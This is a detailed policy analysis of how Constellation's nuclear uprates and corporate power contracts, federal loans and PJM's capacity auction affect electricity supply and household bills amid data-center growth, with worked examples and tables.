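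Some of these contracts begin after a gap in which the state support has already ended. Walmart's terms start in 2029 and 2030. Constellation's newer long-term contracts, for about 920 megawatts including Walmart's, begin between 2029 and 2032, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Some reactors may therefore have neither a state guarantee nor a corporate buyer for a couple of years, which would be very profitable for Constellation if prices stay high.

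### Federal loans

Unlike a grant, a government loan has to be repaid with interest, so a $1 billion loan costs taxpayers $1 billion only if the borrower defaults and the government recovers nothing. Taxpayers usually bear the cost of a below-market interest rate plus the risk of default. If the government charged 1.5 percentage points less than private lenders, for example, a $1 billion loan would save the borrower about $15 million in the first year.

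Constellation borrowed that amount to restart the 835-megawatt Crane reactor in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island unit 1, which shut down in 2019. The loan would cover most of the restart's estimated $1.6 billion cost. Constellation already had a 20-year contract with Microsoft for the reactor when the government finalized the loan in November 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania*, 2025).

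Asianet Newsable's *Constellation Energy Stock Jumps After Hours On $1B DOE Loan* reports that Greg Beard, then an adviser to the department's loan office, said Constellation could have funded the restart on its own, but that the loan would make electricity cheaper. Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because a competitive producer doesn't cut its prices when its interest bill falls. The loan could lower market prices by adding supply, but if Constellation would have restarted the reactor anyway, the benefit goes mostly to its shareholders, or to Microsoft if their contract shares it.

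On October 5, 2026, the day before Google's announcement, the government offered a larger loan to Vistra, another competitive power producer. The conditional commitment of up to $4.2 billion would finance 433 megawatts of uprates and other work at three plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026). Vistra must still meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before it receives any money. According to Vistra, Meta has agreed to buy the same 433 megawatts, along with 2,176 megawatts of existing output.

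Constellation's commitment, for up to $5 billion, is also conditional. Adding the $9.2 billion to the cost of nuclear subsidies would be wrong because neither company had a final loan when its commitment was announced, and because loans have to be repaid.

Taxpayers take on some risk. The same loan program lost about $500 million when Solyndra, a solar panel maker, went bankrupt in 2011. Constellation and Vistra are much stronger borrowers because they have many plants already earning money, and a long contract with Microsoft or Meta makes repayment more likely. But the contract helps less if construction goes badly, because an unfinished uprate produces no extra power to sell.

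### Whether customers have already paid for these plants

Critics of the corporate contracts object that electricity customers kept these reactors open when nobody else would, and technology companies are now buying the output. The objection is strongest at Quad Cities and Salem, where customers helped support the plants through years of low electricity prices and neither program gave them a share of the profits when prices rose.

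It is weaker at Braidwood and Byron, where customers have already received far more than they paid. In 2027 they lose protection from high prices, which may be worth more to them in the next few years than it was in the last five.

Constellation argues that private buyers can now provide the support that ratepayers used to. At Clinton, Meta takes over ratepayers' risk that power prices will fall too low to keep the plant open. That benefit could be large if electricity is cheap in the 2030s. At today's prices, though, the carbon mitigation program pays ratepayers, so letting it expire doesn't save them money.

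Illinois customers also benefited, even without a refund. If Exelon was telling the truth about its losses, the plants would have closed without their payments, and northern Illinois would now have several thousand fewer megawatts during a shortage. The payments kept the plants running but didn't give customers a share in them. The 2021 law shows that a state can ask for both if it asks while the owner still needs help.

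The federal government still supports the new output when companies buy it under private contracts. Constellation can sell an uprate's electricity to Google at whatever price the two agreed on and still claim the full tax credit.

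## How data center demand raises the price of capacity

The capacity that PJM has secured for the year starting in June 2028 is worth $16.4 billion at auction prices, up from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024, though mostly the same plants supply it. A reactor with 1,000 megawatts of capacity to sell earned about $10.6 million at the 2024 price and would earn about $119 million at the 2028 price, without producing any more electricity.

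Ordinary ratepayers pay most of that money through a charge that few of them can find on their bills. Knowing how PJM sets the price helps in working out how much of the increase data centers caused.

### From a forecast to a charge

PJM holds an auction for each delivery year, which runs from June 1 to May 31. The auction normally takes place three years ahead, but delays have shortened the gap. The July 2026 auction came about 23 months before the year it covers. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives most of the figures for that auction.

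PJM starts with a forecast of the year's highest demand. For 2028/29, the forecast was 165,954 megawatts, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). Utilities tell PJM which data centers and other large loads they expect, and PJM adds the ones it accepts to the forecast.

PJM then adds a reserve of 20%, enough that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. Because plants break down, gas supplies freeze and the wind drops, PJM counts only the output it expects from each plant when the risk of a shortage is highest. On average, that is about 78% of what the plants could produce at full power. Multiplying the three numbers (165,954 × 1.20 × 0.783) gives a requirement of roughly 156,000 megawatts. Plants sell their capacity in the auction in these discounted megawatts.

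If PJM bought exactly that amount, the price could jump from almost nothing to the maximum when supply fell one megawatt short. PJM therefore uses a sloping demand curve, paying a high price when supply is below the requirement, less when supply is above it, and nothing once the surplus reaches a few percent. The height of the curve depends on what a new plant would cost to build, minus what it would earn from selling energy. The *Sixth Review of PJM VRR Curve* (2025), by economists at the consulting firm Brattle, found that uncertainty about this cost makes it hard to give investors a stable signal.

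Plant owners then submit offers. Most existing plants have to take part, and PJM caps their offers when a few owners could otherwise push up the price. PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward, and every seller receives the price of the last offer accepted, according to a PJM explanation quoted in Energy Central's *PJM’s Latest Capacity Auction*.

During the delivery year, PJM bills utilities and other electricity suppliers according to how much power their customers use when demand across the region is highest. The suppliers spread the cost over the kilowatt-hours they sell, so households pay for capacity all year, including in April, when there is usually plenty.

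### Why a small increase in demand costs so much

In this invented example, PJM requires 140,000 megawatts and plants offer 144,000, all at low prices. The demand curve falls evenly from $400 per megawatt-day at 140,000 megawatts to zero at 148,000, so the plants receive $200. Before anyone builds another plant, data centers raise the requirement by 1%, which moves the whole curve 1,400 megawatts to the right.

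| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 140,000 MW | 141,400 MW |
| Capacity sold | 144,000 MW | 144,000 MW |
| Price per megawatt-day | $200 | $270 |
| Cost for the year | $10.5 billion | $14.2 billion |

The capacity requirement rose by 1%, and the cost of meeting it rose by 35%. If the data centers pay for their 1% share, they contribute about $140 million, and everyone else pays about $3.5 billion more than before for the same plants.

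The effect is weaker when many plants are competing to sell, because cheap capacity that would otherwise go unsold can meet the new demand. In PJM's auction for 2022/23, more than 22,000 megawatts of offers from generators and demand response went unsold. That fell to about 8,500 for 2024/25 and about 1,000 for 2025/26. PJM changed how it rates plants before the 2025/26 auction, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but competition had clearly fallen a lot.

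### Prices since 2024 and what they cost a household

Suppose a household uses 3 kilowatts when the region's demand peaks, for example by running an air conditioner and a few appliances. At $325 per megawatt-day, one kilowatt costs 32.5 cents a day, so the household owes 97.5 cents a day, or about $356 a year. The table applies the same calculation to the five PJM-wide prices listed in the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026).

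| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Temporary price cap | PJM-wide supply | Cost of 3 kW for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | None | Met the requirement | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | None | Met the requirement | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $329.17 | Met the requirement | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $333.44 | About 6,600 MW short | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $325.00 | 6,831 MW short | $356 |

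For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, the cost of capacity rose from about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour to about 3.3 cents. These figures are slightly too high because PJM applies the same discount to customers' demand as to plants, which would reduce the $356 to about $335. Some places paid far more than the PJM-wide price. In the most expensive zone, around Baltimore, the price for 2025/26 reached $466.35 per megawatt-day, according to a complaint from the Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of state offices and consumer organizations. At that price, 3 kilowatts cost $511 a year.

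Some documents give the 2027/28 shortfall as 6,517 megawatts because PJM subtracts the demand of customers who had agreed to use less when prices rise. It was the first time the region as a whole had missed its requirement. A shortfall doesn't mean blackouts will follow. PJM (2026) still expects a reserve of 14.7% for 2028/29, but that leaves less spare capacity for a heat wave or a series of breakdowns.

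### The price cap

The last three auctions ended at a price cap that PJM had agreed on with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The agreement, which originally covered two auctions, also set a minimum price to reassure plant owners. In February 2026, PJM asked FERC to extend both limits through 2029/30 while it arranged an extra purchase of supply and reviewed its markets (PJM, 2026). FERC approved the extension.

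For 2029/30 the price must be between $181.91 and $337.83, as Liu (2026) reported in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*. The household in the example would therefore pay between $199 and $370.

Prices would have kept climbing without the cap. When PJM simulated the auctions without the price limits, the price was $388.57 for 2026/27, $529.80 for 2027/28 and $554.72 for 2028/29. In the 2028/29 simulation, the price in northern Illinois reached $776.69. PJM cautions that plant owners might have made different offers without a cap.

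The market monitor estimated that the cap saved $3.2 billion in the first of the three auctions, according to Utility Dive, and $9.9 billion in the second. PJM's simulation implies another $13.3 billion for the third. By these estimates, the cap has prevented a total of about $26 billion in charges, almost as much as the monitor attributes to data centers.

In the July simulation, the extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 megawatts of supply, because PJM had already accepted nearly everything on offer. But high prices are supposed to bring in new plants over several years, and PJM warns that a cap can discourage that investment. New Jersey's investigators concluded that investors were also wary because nobody knew how many data centers would be built and because PJM kept considering major changes to its rules.

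Once the price reaches the cap, further demand from data centers cannot raise it. The added demand makes the shortfall larger, so other ratepayers pay the same price for somewhat less reliability.

### Why bills move less, or later

PJM's auction prices take time to reach customers. The jump from $28.92 to $269.92 was set in a July 2024 auction and took effect in June 2025. The July 2026 result should change bills very little when it takes effect in June 2028, Utility Dive reported, because it is close to the price for the year before.

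Customers whose suppliers own power plants or bought capacity earlier avoid much of the increase, which is why PJM says its $16.4 billion total is not the same as the cost to customers. Utilities that meet their needs outside the auction committed another 10,864 megawatts for 2028/29, which the total excludes. Many utilities in states with retail competition buy their default supply in overlapping contracts, so a new price reaches their customers in stages. In northern Illinois, the refunds from Constellation's plants offset some of the increase until May 2027.

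Capacity is also a fairly small part of the cost of electricity. It made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5% in 2024, according to Utility Dive. The 2025 figure includes five months at the old price, so it understates the share at current prices. Maryland's consumer advocate estimated that the 2025/26 auction could raise bills in the state by 2% to 24%, depending on where the customer lived.

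### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, can see plant owners' offers. It reruns the auction with the same offers but without data centers in the demand forecast, and attributes the difference in cost to data centers. The company has also used reruns to study other questions. Its *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), for example, uses them to examine the effect of the price limits.

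Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the latest auction and $29.4 billion of the last four. The final column below shows each percentage applied to the household in the example.

| Delivery year | Total at auction prices | Attributed to data centers | Share | Household's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% | $186 |
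| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | $162 |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | $146 |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | $135 |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% | $629 |

Data centers would add about $11 a month to this household's capacity charges in 2028/29. They account for 38% of the total cost of capacity, which makes it about 62% higher than it would have been without them.

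The cap limits the actual price, and the minimum limits how far the price can drop in a rerun, so the falling percentages don't mean that data centers are becoming less important. The monitor has said that its figures for 2026/27 and 2027/28 would have been higher without these limits.

Most of the 2025/26 cost came from data centers that were not yet running. When the monitor removed the forecast growth in data centers, the total fell by about $7.7 billion, according to figures in RTO Insider, a trade publication. Removing existing data centers as well brought the reduction to $9.3 billion. The $29.4 billion for all four auctions also includes both existing data centers and forecast growth.

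A rule for new data centers could therefore prevent much, but not all, of the future cost. The monitor wants new data centers to bring their own generation. It expects this to limit or eliminate the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, but the effect of data centers already on the grid would remain, the American Public Power Association reported.

### What the estimate assumes

The $29.4 billion is the increase in payments to power plants. Operating data centers share it with other ratepayers, because both pay the higher price. If data centers used 5% of the power at the peak, they would pay about 5% of the charges. But a data center that is in the forecast and never opens pays nothing, and the remaining customers cover its share.

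The rerun also holds the supply of plants constant. Without data centers, prices would have been lower, and some owners would probably have closed plants or canceled expansions, which would have made the price higher than in the rerun. This matters little for a single auction at short notice, when owners can't do much to change supply. It matters more for a total over four years of auctions, and is a reason to treat $29.4 billion as a rough figure. The price limits bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

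Removing existing data centers from the calculation also raises a question of fairness, because some have been on the grid for many years. The price would fall too if the monitor removed every steel mill or every house built since 2010. The calculation shows what the price would be without a group of customers, but not whether those customers have less right to the old supply than their neighbors do.

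On March 4, 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data center companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by the companies' electricity needs. Bowring said they could not keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys in the same auction.

### Other reasons for high prices

The monitor estimates that even without data centers, 2025/26 capacity would have cost about $5.4 billion, more than double the previous year's total. Part of that increase only reflects the return of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, to the auction, and the rest has several causes.

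According to Bresler (2024), a PJM executive, PJM had changed how it rated plants, given more weight to extreme weather in its model, and raised the required reserve from 14.7% to 17.8%. The forecast peak also rose by 3,243 megawatts, to 153,883, according to PJM's *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters*. With the old reserve, the higher forecast would have required about 3,700 more megawatts of plants, before any discount for reliability. The larger reserve added about 4,800 megawatts, so it raised the requirement in that auction more than a year's growth in demand did.

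Some of these changes were probably overdue, since a plant that freezes in a winter storm is worth less than its rated capacity suggests. But the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks PJM got the calculation wrong. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report that the firm spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to set its reserve. They blame PJM's design choices for most of the increase in bills and estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells energy research, and only subscribers can see its full method, so outsiders will find the estimate hard to check.

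PJM (2024) also challenged the monitor's reruns in its October response to the monitor's first report on the 2025/26 auction. That report dealt with the auction's rules, not data centers. PJM calculated that prices would have reached the maximum everywhere if it had adopted the monitor's recommendations from the previous year. The result of a rerun can therefore depend heavily on what else the analyst changes, but PJM's response doesn't refute the later estimates for data centers.

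Plants were closing at the same time. Generating capacity inside PJM fell from about 198,700 megawatts for 2021/22 to 186,100 for 2025/26, before any discount for reliability. It has since risen to 193,400. PJM made the shortage worse by leaving out of its auctions some plants it was paying to stay open past their planned retirement. Utility Dive reported an estimate from PJM's state regulators that excluding two such plants from the next auction would add about $14.5 billion to costs. PJM changed its approach and offered 1,637 megawatts from these plants in the 2026/27 auction (Langbein, 2025, *2026/2027 BRA Auction Results*).

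New plants have been slow to replace the old ones. As of July 2025, PJM had approved more than 46,000 megawatts of projects that had not yet been built. PJM (2025) attributes the delays to permits, supply chains and changing costs. The July 2026 auction brought in only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, down from 774 in the previous auction. The nuclear uprates could add more capacity, but most are due too late for the years in the table.

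Greene and Willey of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, put more weight on how suppliers buy capacity. Their article, *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* (2026), argues that the market has come to depend too much on short-term prices. If suppliers had bought more of their capacity years earlier under long contracts, the same shortage would have cost their customers less.

These explanations are compatible with the monitor's, but adding their dollar figures together can count the same price increase twice. Suppose a grid is 3,000 megawatts short after data centers added 3,000 megawatts of demand and owners closed 3,000 megawatts of plants. Undoing either change alone would eliminate the shortage. If analysts reran the auction without the data centers, they would attribute the whole price increase to data centers, and if they reran it without the retirements, they would attribute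 the whole increase to retirements.

The rule changes and closures explain a good part of the first jump, in 2024, but data centers better explain why the shortage has lasted and grown. PJM says the higher demand forecast for 2028/29 was largely due to large loads. Its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the 2027/28 shortfall to an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and supply chain problems.

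### Data centers that may never exist

Developers often ask several utilities for power at once. A company that wants to build one 500-megawatt data center might apply to four utilities and build where it can connect soonest. If each utility thinks the project has a 50% chance of being built in its area and adds 250 megawatts to its forecast, PJM's total includes 1,000 megawatts for that one project. Other developers request power before they have a tenant or financing, because a site with a grid connection is worth more.

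Utilities have little reason to be strict about these requests, because large new customers help justify new investment in their networks, on which they earn a return. But PJM reviews the utilities' numbers, and PJM (2025) said this made the 2026 large-load forecast significantly lower than the utilities' submissions.

That forecast may still be too high. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents the state's ratepayers, pointed out in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) that Exelon, which owns several large utilities in PJM, had cut its "high probability" projects from 18 gigawatts to 11 in about six months. The office asked PJM to update its numbers before the December auction. PJM (2026) replied that it had already asked FERC to let it leave out new large loads that did not bring their own capacity, which would presumably exclude projects that weren't real. In October,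 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan.

In November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the lower forecasts could shrink PJM's planned extra purchase of supply from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630. But the forecast for the December auction is 5,963 megawatts higher than the one PJM used in July.

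Consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone the auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, as Howland reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026). PJM's board refused, and on November 27 advocates from five states took the request to FERC. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) describes PJM's objections. PJM's lawyers said uncertainty about data centers was no different from other uncertainty in forecasts. The chair of its board, Paula Conboy, said a late postponement would disrupt the market and warned that removing the demand could leave PJM with too little capacity. FERC had not ruled by December 7, two days before bidding was due to open.

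PJM's comparison with ordinary forecasting is weak, because one canceled data center campus can remove as much demand as a small city. Conboy warns, more persuasively, that if PJM leaves data centers out of its forecast and they get built, it will have bought too little capacity, and households could face outages as well as high prices.

A modest correction to the demand forecast might not save customers anything in this auction. In July, supply was 6,831 megawatts below the requirement, and PJM assumes that the price would still have been $325 if supply had just met it. Removing 1,000 megawatts of data centers that won't be built would therefore probably have reduced the shortfall without changing the price. To lower the price, PJM would have to remove considerably more, as the advocates want.

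### The $70-a-month estimate

AlSammarraie's article, which nuclear-news reposted as *AI's real bottleneck is electricity. Who will pay for it?* (2026), cites a much larger estimate of the cost to households from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The group estimates that a typical PJM household could pay another $70 a month by 2028 "if current trends continue". The article doesn't give the starting year, the level of household demand or the assumption about the price cap, all of which make a big difference to the estimate.

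The 3-kilowatt household will pay about $27 more a month for capacity in 2028/29 than in 2024/25. For capacity alone to add $70 a month at the capped price, a household would need to use nearly 8 kilowatts at the peak. At the uncapped price of $554.72, it would need to use about 4.4 kilowatts, which is plausible for a large house with central air conditioning.

The estimate therefore probably assumes that the cap would expire, or includes other costs such as energy and power lines. The timing fits an assumption that the cap would expire. Particle.news' *Lawmakers and PJM Monitor Press Consumer Protections as Board Preps Data‑Center Rules* reported a related estimate from the same group, of up to $163 billion through 2033, in November 2025, three months before PJM asked to extend the cap.

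Because the cap lasts until May 2030, $70 a month is too high for a typical household's capacity costs in 2028. It is also well above the $11 a month that the monitor attributes to data centers. An increase of that size would be much more plausible if the cap ends in 2030 and supply is still short.

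## Whether the nuclear contracts ease the shortage

PJM's July auction left the region 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity it wanted for 2028/29, and the uprates for Google and Amazon will add 1,080. The uprates will ease the shortage only if the new data centers that come with them use less than about 1,100 megawatts in total. Neither company has published how much power those data centers will use.

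### What the new output does to prices

PJM counts about 95% of a reactor's output as capacity, compared with an average of 78% for all plants, because reactors rarely fail when demand peaks. The uprates would count as roughly 1,030 megawatts, or 15% of July's shortfall. PJM's demand forecast rose by more than five times that amount between the July auction and the one due in December.

Constellation can offer an uprate in an auction before finishing it, as long as it expects the extra output to be ready by June 1, when the delivery year starts. If it finishes an uprate in the fall of 2032, the extra output first counts for a full year starting in June 2033.

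If all 1,080 megawatts had been ready for the July auction, the price would still have been $325 per megawatt-day, because the remaining shortage would have kept it at the cap. PJM would have bought more capacity at that price, so total charges would have risen by about $120 million, or 0.7%. In return, customers would have had a slightly more reliable grid, with an expected reserve of a little over 15% instead of 14.7%.

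The cap ends in May 2030, before most of the uprates are due. If PJM is still several thousand megawatts short by then, the price will probably be at the top of the demand curve, and the uprates will barely lower it. If supply is close to the requirement, however, the uprates could bring the "significant cost savings for the system" that Corio (2026) expects. In the earlier invented market, where 144,000 megawatts sold for $200, another 1,000 megawatts would lower the price to $150 and the annual cost from $10.5 billion to $7.9 billion.

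Energy prices have no such cap, so they should fall as soon as the uprates start running. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, and each megawatt-hour it adds replaces one from the most expensive plant PJM would otherwise use. Suppose the price rises by $1 per megawatt-hour for every additional 2,000 megawatts of generation PJM needs. With the uprates running 90% of the time, the average price would fall by about 50 cents per megawatt-hour, saving a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month about $5 a year.

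Across PJM, the saving would come to almost $400 million a year, which is small next to recent cost increases. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that wholesale costs had reached $56.7 billion by August, up 46% from a year earlier, because both energy and capacity had become more expensive. The saving would disappear if new data centers used as much power as the uprates produce.

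### How much must come from elsewhere

If Google builds enough data centers in PJM to use all 3,590 megawatts it has contracted for, 2,700 megawatts will have to come from other sources, because the uprates add only 890. If Google's demand grows by only 890 megawatts, the uprates will cover it.

PJM requires about 0.94 megawatts of capacity for each megawatt of demand, after adding a 20% reserve and applying a discount for the average plant's unreliability. The table is based on the assumptions that the data centers run at full power when the region's demand peaks and that PJM counts 95% of the uprates' capacity.

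| | Demand grows by 3,590 MW | Demand grows by 890 MW |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear output | 890 MW | 890 MW |
| Needed from elsewhere, without a reserve | 2,700 MW | 0 |
| Capacity required, with the reserve | 3,373 MW | 836 MW |
| Capacity the uprates count as | 846 MW | 846 MW |
| Capacity needed from elsewhere | 2,527 MW | None, with about 10 MW to spare |

The reserve makes little difference to the smaller case because a reactor is more dependable than the average plant. If PJM added 20% to demand and counted every plant at full power, the gaps would be 3,418 and 178 megawatts.

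The new supply from Google's contracts would cover about 900 megawatts of new demand, an amount that a single very large data center campus can use. In the larger case, the shortfall of 2,527 megawatts is almost five times what new plants and upgrades contributed to the July auction. The same calculation for Amazon, with 690 megawatts of demand and 190 megawatts of new output, gives a shortfall of about 470 megawatts.

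These gaps don't necessarily add to July's shortfall, since PJM may already have some of the data centers in its forecast, and some may already be running. If Google signed the contracts entirely for existing data centers, the full 890 megawatts would ease the shortage. That seems unlikely, because Corio says the growth of Google's data centers is driving the uprates, but she doesn't say how large that growth is.

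Google could fairly respond that it would build the data centers even without the Constellation contracts. If so, the contracts improve the balance of supply and demand by up to 890 megawatts, however much power the data centers use. That is a good reason to prefer expansion with the contracts to expansion without them, but households could still be worse off than if Google had not expanded at all.

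### The years before the uprates arrive

A developer can build a data center in about two years once it has a site and a grid connection, but the last of Google's uprates may not arrive until late 2032. The next table shows the more favorable case, in which the uprates eventually match the demand. It assumes that all 890 megawatts of data centers are running by June 2029 and that Constellation finishes a fifth of the uprates each year from 2028 to 2032. The figures are plain megawatts, with no reserve added.

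| Year starting in June | Data centers | Finished uprates | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 890 MW | 178 MW | 712 MW |
| 2030 | 890 MW | 356 MW | 534 MW |
| 2031 | 890 MW | 534 MW | 356 MW |
| 2032 | 890 MW | 712 MW | 178 MW |
| 2033 | 890 MW | 890 MW | 0 |

Google's targets suggest a similar pace. The Department of Energy wants uprates and restarted reactors to add 5,000 megawatts by 2030, and Corio expects Google's agreements to provide nearly a quarter of that by the end of the decade. Restarting the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa should add just over 600 megawatts, and two plants in Georgia should add about 96, according to World Nuclear News. That leaves at most about 550 megawatts from the Constellation uprates by then, a little over 60% of their total.

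Workers can replace a turbine only while the reactor is shut down, and they usually wait for a refueling outage. If the equipment or the license amendment isn't ready in time, the next chance may be 18 months to two years away. According to the American Nuclear Society, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected a Constellation uprate application for an unnamed reactor in the last quarter of 2026.

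A September 2026 study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission by the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics and two partners found that PJM's reliability could start failing by 2030 if data centers keep growing. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, compared with the one day in ten years it plans for (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). The worst case is not a forecast, but even a much milder shortage would arrive before many of the uprates.

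Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, thinks waiting for new supply would be the bigger mistake. He told analysts in August that existing plants would be the "bedrock" of the early data economy, and that the industry would never get built if every data center had to wait for a new power plant. Waiting would "hand over the keys to China", he said, according to the American Nuclear Society.

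He is right that strictly requiring new plants first would delay many data centers. But connecting data centers early leads to higher prices or a smaller reserve, and under PJM's current rules other customers share those effects. Data centers could avoid much of this by switching to batteries or cutting their use during the few hours a year when supply is tightest. Google and Constellation have agreed to look at storage and demand response, giving priority to near-term projects in PJM. So far, they have announced no megawatts from that part of the deal.

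### Whether Constellation would have built the uprates anyway

In May 2024, more than two years before the Google and Amazon contracts, Dominguez told analysts that uprates would eventually add about 1,000 megawatts to Constellation's fleet. The company was already spending $800 million to add 135 of those megawatts at two Illinois plants, according to Bloomberg's *Top US Nuke Plant Owner Wants to Add Equivalent of One Reactor* (2024). Constellation credited the 2022 tax incentives, not a technology company, for its renewed interest in uprates.

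The uprates that Constellation has since tied to corporate contracts come to about 1,140 megawatts: 890 for Google, 190 for Amazon, and 30 each for Meta and Walmart. That total is close to what Dominguez had already planned. Four of the six plants in the Google deal are in Illinois, and Corio doesn't say whether the 890 megawatts include any of the 135 megawatts.

Market conditions have also improved since he made those plans. Capacity prices jumped two months later and have stayed high. With the federal investment credit, the uprates for Google need to earn about $50 per megawatt-hour, including about $44 to cover their cost and an 8% return and perhaps $6 for fuel. If capacity stayed at $325 per megawatt-day, capacity payments would provide about $14 of the $50, and energy sales would have to bring in the other $36. If capacity fell back to its 2024 price, energy sales would have to bring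 in about $49.

PJM's average energy price was a little over $30 per megawatt-hour in 2023 and 2024. An owner who expects today's higher prices to last could build the uprates without a contract, but one who expects prices to return to 2024 levels would want somebody else to take the risk. The Illinois projects also cost about $5,900 per kilowatt, while Constellation estimates roughly $4,800 for Google's. At the higher cost, the uprates would need to earn about $10 more per megawatt-hour.

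Constellation canceled a round of uprates more than a decade ago, when cheap gas and renewables made it hard for reactors to compete, and in 2024 it had committed money to only a small part of the 1,000 megawatts. It probably would have built many of the uprates anyway, but more slowly, and would have dropped some if prices fell. If half would have happened without the contracts, Google and Amazon are responsible for 540 of the 1,080 new megawatts.

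### What the contracts for existing output change

The other 3,200 megawatts come from reactors that will keep supplying the grid, and their capacity still counts toward the auction. If a data center took power directly from a reactor instead, the grid could lose supply.

The contracts could also preserve supply by keeping open a reactor that would otherwise close. The best precedent is Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois, which is outside PJM. Clinton risked closing when its state support ended in 2027, according to KTVU's *Meta inks nuclear power deal with Constellation Energy*. Meta's contract now supports another 20 years of operation.

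A renewed license doesn't guarantee that a reactor will keep running. Constellation warned in *NRC Renews Operating Licenses for Clinton and Dresden* (2025) that "actual operation is contingent on each plant's financial viability". Reactors in PJM can easily meet that condition for now. At the current capacity price, a reactor with costs of $34.50 per megawatt-hour, the most that Illinois guarantees, needs only about $20 per megawatt-hour from energy sales. If prices collapsed, the federal tax credit would help until the end of 2032.

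The contracts matter more after that, when a reactor could face low prices with no subsidy. If they lower the chance of closure in the late 2030s by five percentage points, they preserve, on average, 160 of the 3,200 megawatts. The five points are a guess, but even a generous guess makes this benefit smaller than that of the uprates.

There is only weak evidence that Amazon's money decided whether Constellation would relicense Calvert Cliffs. Nuclear News' *Constellation considers advanced nuclear in Maryland* (2025) reported that the company already planned to relicense the plant for another 20 years when it filed its Maryland proposals. Constellation's web page *Calvert Cliffs Clean Energy Center* says only that revenue from the Amazon deal helps "position" the plant for relicensing.

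Other buyers may find it harder to get stable prices, because less nuclear power is now available to a city utility or rural cooperative that wants a 15-year contract. Constellation's reactors produced 44,160 gigawatt-hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society, and the existing output promised to Google and Amazon would be about 15% of that. The share is nearly a quarter if it includes Meta's contract for the Clinton plant and the roughly 890 megawatts of existing output that Constellation sold to other buyers that spring.

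Suppliers that serve households usually buy only a few years ahead, and they can buy from gas plants and traders as well as reactors. If having fewer sellers raised the fixed price they pay by $1 per megawatt-hour, a home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more a year. But Google would have needed protection from high prices anyway, so its contracts remove both a large buyer and a large seller from the market for fixed-price power. If all the demand is new, the effect on everyone else depends mostly on how supply compares with demand.

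Google could have signed with a new plant instead. Thomas (2026) argues in *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* that developers need contracts with data centers before they can start. More than 55,000 megawatts of projects have already cleared PJM's review of new connections. Thomas leads a trade group for power producers, so he has an interest in more such contracts, but a 15-year commitment for 2,700 megawatts is the kind that persuades banks to finance a plant. Google might have had to wait into the 2030s for a new plant, because new gas plants face long waits for turbines and Google wants carbon-free power. A contract for existing output is quicker because nothing has to be built, but it adds no supply.

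If PJM required new data centers to bring their own generation, as its market monitor wants, Google could count its uprates but not its 2,700 megawatts of existing output. The rule would hurt Constellation, since most of the output it has to sell already exists. Constellation's objection that the rule would delay data centers is still valid, but the monitor responds that other customers shouldn't pay to avoid that delay.

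The state consumer advocates want data centers taken out of the December forecast. They argue that leaving them in threatens reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars, Howland reported. But taking them out would not add supply, and Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70,000 megawatts by 2038. The uprates for Google and Amazon would cover about 1.5% of that increase.

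## Who pays for power lines and substations

Constellation's contracts with Google and Amazon are for electricity, but a data center also needs power lines and substations to deliver it. Other ratepayers can pay for those even when the region has plenty of power plants. These charges are smaller than those from the capacity market, since transmission makes up only about 13% of an average bill, but they last longer because utilities recover the cost of a line over decades.

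### PJM's rules for three kinds of equipment

PJM divides its region into 22 transmission zones, which mostly match utilities' territories. It usually assigns the cost of new equipment to whole zones, even when a single customer created the need for it.

| Equipment | Example | Who plans it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection for one data center | A substation on the site and a short line to it | The utility | The data center if the utility charges it directly, otherwise everyone in the zone |
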